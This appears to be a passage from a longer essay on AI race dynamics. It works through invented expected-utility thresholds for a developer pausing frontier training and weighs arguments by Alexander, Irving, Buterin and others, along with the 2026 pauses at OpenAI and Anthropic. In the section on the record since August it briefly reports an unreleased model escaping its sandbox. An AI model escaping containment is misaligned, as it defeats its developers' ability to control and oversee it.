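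If the developer in the worked example stops, it might trigger a general slowdown. If we assume, again with invented numbers, that the slowdown would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe and that a safe outcome would score 0.9, halfway between a safe win for the developer and one for the rival, the slowdown would be worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If nobody follows, the developer is in the same position as if it had held back, which is worth 0.594.

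Let q be the chance that stopping triggers the slowdown. Under expected utility, stopping is at least as good as racing if

0.855q + 0.594(1 − q) ≥ 0.685,

which requires q to be at least 0.091/0.261, or about 35%.

Irving's version lets the developer resume if nobody follows. Suppose the delay cuts its chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.45. Racing after a failed pause is worth 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.52 = 0.6685, so the developer loses only 0.0165 if the pause fails and gains 0.17 if it succeeds. The chance of success needed to justify pausing drops to about 9%.

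| Rule | Chance needed if stopping is permanent | Chance needed if the developer can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 35% | 9% |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | 23% | 7% |
| Least chance of catastrophe | 13% | 5% |

The rules disagree about whether to stop for good. A developer that thought stopping had a 20% chance of triggering a slowdown should stop if it only wanted to avoid catastrophe, but race under either of the other two rules. If it could reverse the pause, it should pause under all three. Hardly anyone in the dispute discusses decision rules, and for Irving's proposal they may not need to.

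The estimates fed into the rules matter more. A developer that values a rival's safe win at only 0.1 would also place less value on a slowdown that might leave the rival ahead. If a safe slowdown is still worth halfway between the two wins, the developer needs an 82% chance of success to justify stopping for good, and 38% to justify a pause it can reverse. Self-doubt lowers these thresholds. If the developer values a rival's safe win at 0.8 but puts its own risk at 24%, after allowing for the possibility that it has badly misjudged itself, it needs only a 13% chance of success to stop for good and 4% to pause.

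A working Plan C would raise the chance of success needed to justify a pause, but perhaps not by much. Suppose again that a lead lets the winner cut its risk to 5%. A 15% chance of success is enough if the developer still has that lead after a failed pause, but it needs about 36% if the pause uses up the whole lead. So Alexander's worry is strongest for a medium-length lead, which is long enough to reduce risk a lot but short enough for a pause to use up. With a lead of under a month, there is little to save for Plan C, and a six-week pause leaves most of a one-year lead intact.

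A developer that can't put a number on q needs one of the rules for deep uncertainty. Plain maximin again ranks racing and pausing equally. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a developer that can't rule out that q is zero evaluates the pause as if q were zero, and it races because racing scores 0.685 and pausing scores 0.6685. Minimax regret depends on the midpoint of the range of possible values for q, so if the range starts at zero, the rule favors the pause when the top of the range is above about 18%.

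### What a slowdown would be worth

All of these thresholds assume that a general slowdown would turn out well. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that it probably wouldn't. wolajacy attributes AI's rapid progress to an enormous surge of investment and argues that if investors lose confidence, a pause will turn into an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress. Restarting could be difficult. For much the same reason as Bostrom, wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

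In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks there is little risk that a stop would last for an extremely long time. She compares worrying about this to refusing to let someone put out the fire you are standing in for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as people say, they probably won't forget about it.

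In the worked example, the chance a developer would need of triggering a slowdown by stopping depends heavily on how likely that slowdown is to become permanent. Suppose a permanent halt would score 0.1. If the slowdown had a 2% chance of becoming permanent, a developer that had to stop for good would need a 37% chance of triggering it, barely more than before. If that chance were 20%, the developer would need 83%, and even a developer that could reverse its pause would need 46%.

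Grace is more convincing about a short pause. A company that stops training for six weeks and keeps selling its products would not obviously frighten investors away from the whole industry. The investment argument is stronger against a halt of many years, which Lifland thinks safety requires. Even then, the halt would become permanent only if governments or investors kept rejecting a technology whose benefits they could already see.

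### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Alexander considers it easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to get them to stop alone. In theory that is right, because a company that promises to stop only if others do gives up less. Irving objects that such a promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

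OpenAI's situation in September shows what he means. According to Siddiqui, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. At the same time, the company had so little spare computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI had slowed its training that month, a competitor would have struggled to tell whether it was showing restraint or had run short of computers.

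The same problem affects Irving's own pause, because the company has to decide when to resume. It could abandon a slowdown that was about to succeed, or stay stopped while a rival raced ahead in secret. Suppose it makes each mistake 30% of the time, that wrongly resuming destroys the slowdown, and that wrongly staying stopped leaves the company no better off than if it had held back all along. The chance of success needed to justify the pause under expected utility then rises from 9% to about 25%, so most of the advantage of being able to resume comes from using the option correctly.

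A company could reduce the ambiguity by deciding the test in advance. It might announce that it will resume after three months unless at least one of two named rivals has let outside evaluators confirm that its frontier training has stopped. That test could still give the wrong answer, for instance if a rival needed four months to arrange the inspection. But the company's managers wouldn't have to work out the game theory while their competitors were releasing new models, and the rivals would know what they had to do.

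### The record since August

The best evidence on whether others would follow is what companies did in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. So a leading company can pause on its own, at least after an incident like this.

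In September, Altman backed Amodei's call for a slower pace and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also accepted that emphasizing safety more would involve trade-offs (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). OpenAI was clearly following Anthropic, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. CA23 similarly concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

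In November, Anthropic began a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed the CEO's call for guardrails. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", given how close the companies are, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Roger Dearnaley, commenting on that post, says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is part of what Irving proposed.

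Two of the leading companies slowed some of their training within about three months of each other. Neither company's stated reasons support the idea that one was following the other, despite the timing. OpenAI acted after an incident. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained a more capable model.

Lifland's group also thinks the delay achieved much less than it seems to. Research continued during the delay, and their model implies that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they suspect this is slightly too low. They prefer Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. They estimate that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if the company kept up this wait as AI began to automate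 its own development. They estimate a delay of about two months from a 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement.

If that estimate is roughly right, the delay was a weak test of whether rivals would follow, because it gave them little reason to think Anthropic had sacrificed its position. It also gave the public little extra time. Anthropic may have lost very little of its lead, in which case it could try a similar pause again without falling much further behind.

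Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate a slowdown, and Constantin reports that Europe has no equivalent body to ask. A company that pauses alone isn't making an agreement with anyone, so it can begin without a waiver. Competition law becomes a problem if the company later wants to negotiate a common definition of the pause with others.

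On this record, either Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably put the chance that the other would follow a well-designed pause above 9%. But the slowdown in the worked example is much more ambitious, since it cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5%. If that would take years of restraint and China's cooperation, a few months of friendly statements from American executives are weak evidence that one company's pause could achieve it. A slowdown among American companies alone might be more likely but worth less. If it were worth 0.75, for instance, the developer would need about a 20% chance of success to justify a pause it could reverse.

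### "We are the good guys"

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C mainly because anyone can use the same reasoning. He compares Alexander's argument with an openly domineering one for American supremacy in AI. He considers Alexander's far more thoughtful, but says both come down to the claim that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

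Buterin judges Plan C by a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. Symmetric weapons work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric weapons work better for good people. Violence is symmetric, because a bad person's punch hurts just as much. Logical argument is asymmetric, at least ideally, because good people have better evidence to present. Buterin thinks Plan C is symmetric, because a company that wrongly believes it is the careful one can widen its lead just as effectively as a company that is right.

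Part of this objection is about probability, and outside evaluators could partly answer it by comparing the companies. But their reports wouldn't answer Buterin's moral argument, which is that we should treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He suspects that in most conflicts both sides have valid reasons to think they are right, and that being certain doesn't entitle either side to show the other no mercy.

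*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. He says he is entirely in favor of bargains that benefit both sides, which is why his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one, but he rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, everyone should press the better side to surrender. He argues that good people shouldn't desert the Ukrainian army on the grounds that war is evil, and that a country that wants nuclear disarmament shouldn't give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

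Pace offers his own analogies. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, a country races to gain the power to threaten human extinction so that a worse country can't use the same threat first.

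Each set of analogies depends on something the other side disputes. The government in Pace's analogy has already stopped the first militia and is free to stop the second, so it is choosing in a world where something like Plan A has worked. Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can stop everyone. But his examples lack the feature that makes AI unusual, which is that the developer in the worked example imposes its risk by winning. Ukraine's army doesn't have a 15% chance of destroying the world each time it wins, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them.

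Mowshowitz says that he isn't a deontologist, meaning someone who judges acts by duties as well as by their results, but that building something that might kill everyone looks evil by deontological standards. A strict deontologist would find the thresholds irrelevant and would also have to reject Irving's pause, or at least the part where the company resumes racing if nobody follows. A more moderate view might allow a company to build dangerous AI only after it had made a serious attempt to stop the race. On that view, a conditional pause would be something like a duty as well as a good bet, since a company that hadn't tried one could hardly claim to have run out of alternatives.

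Soares comes close to this position, since he thinks anyone who races must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. He complains that Anthropic's leaders pass up easy chances to do so. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei talked instead about Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. A plain answer to Cooper's question would have raised awareness without reducing Anthropic's lead, so even a supporter of Plan C could have asked for one.
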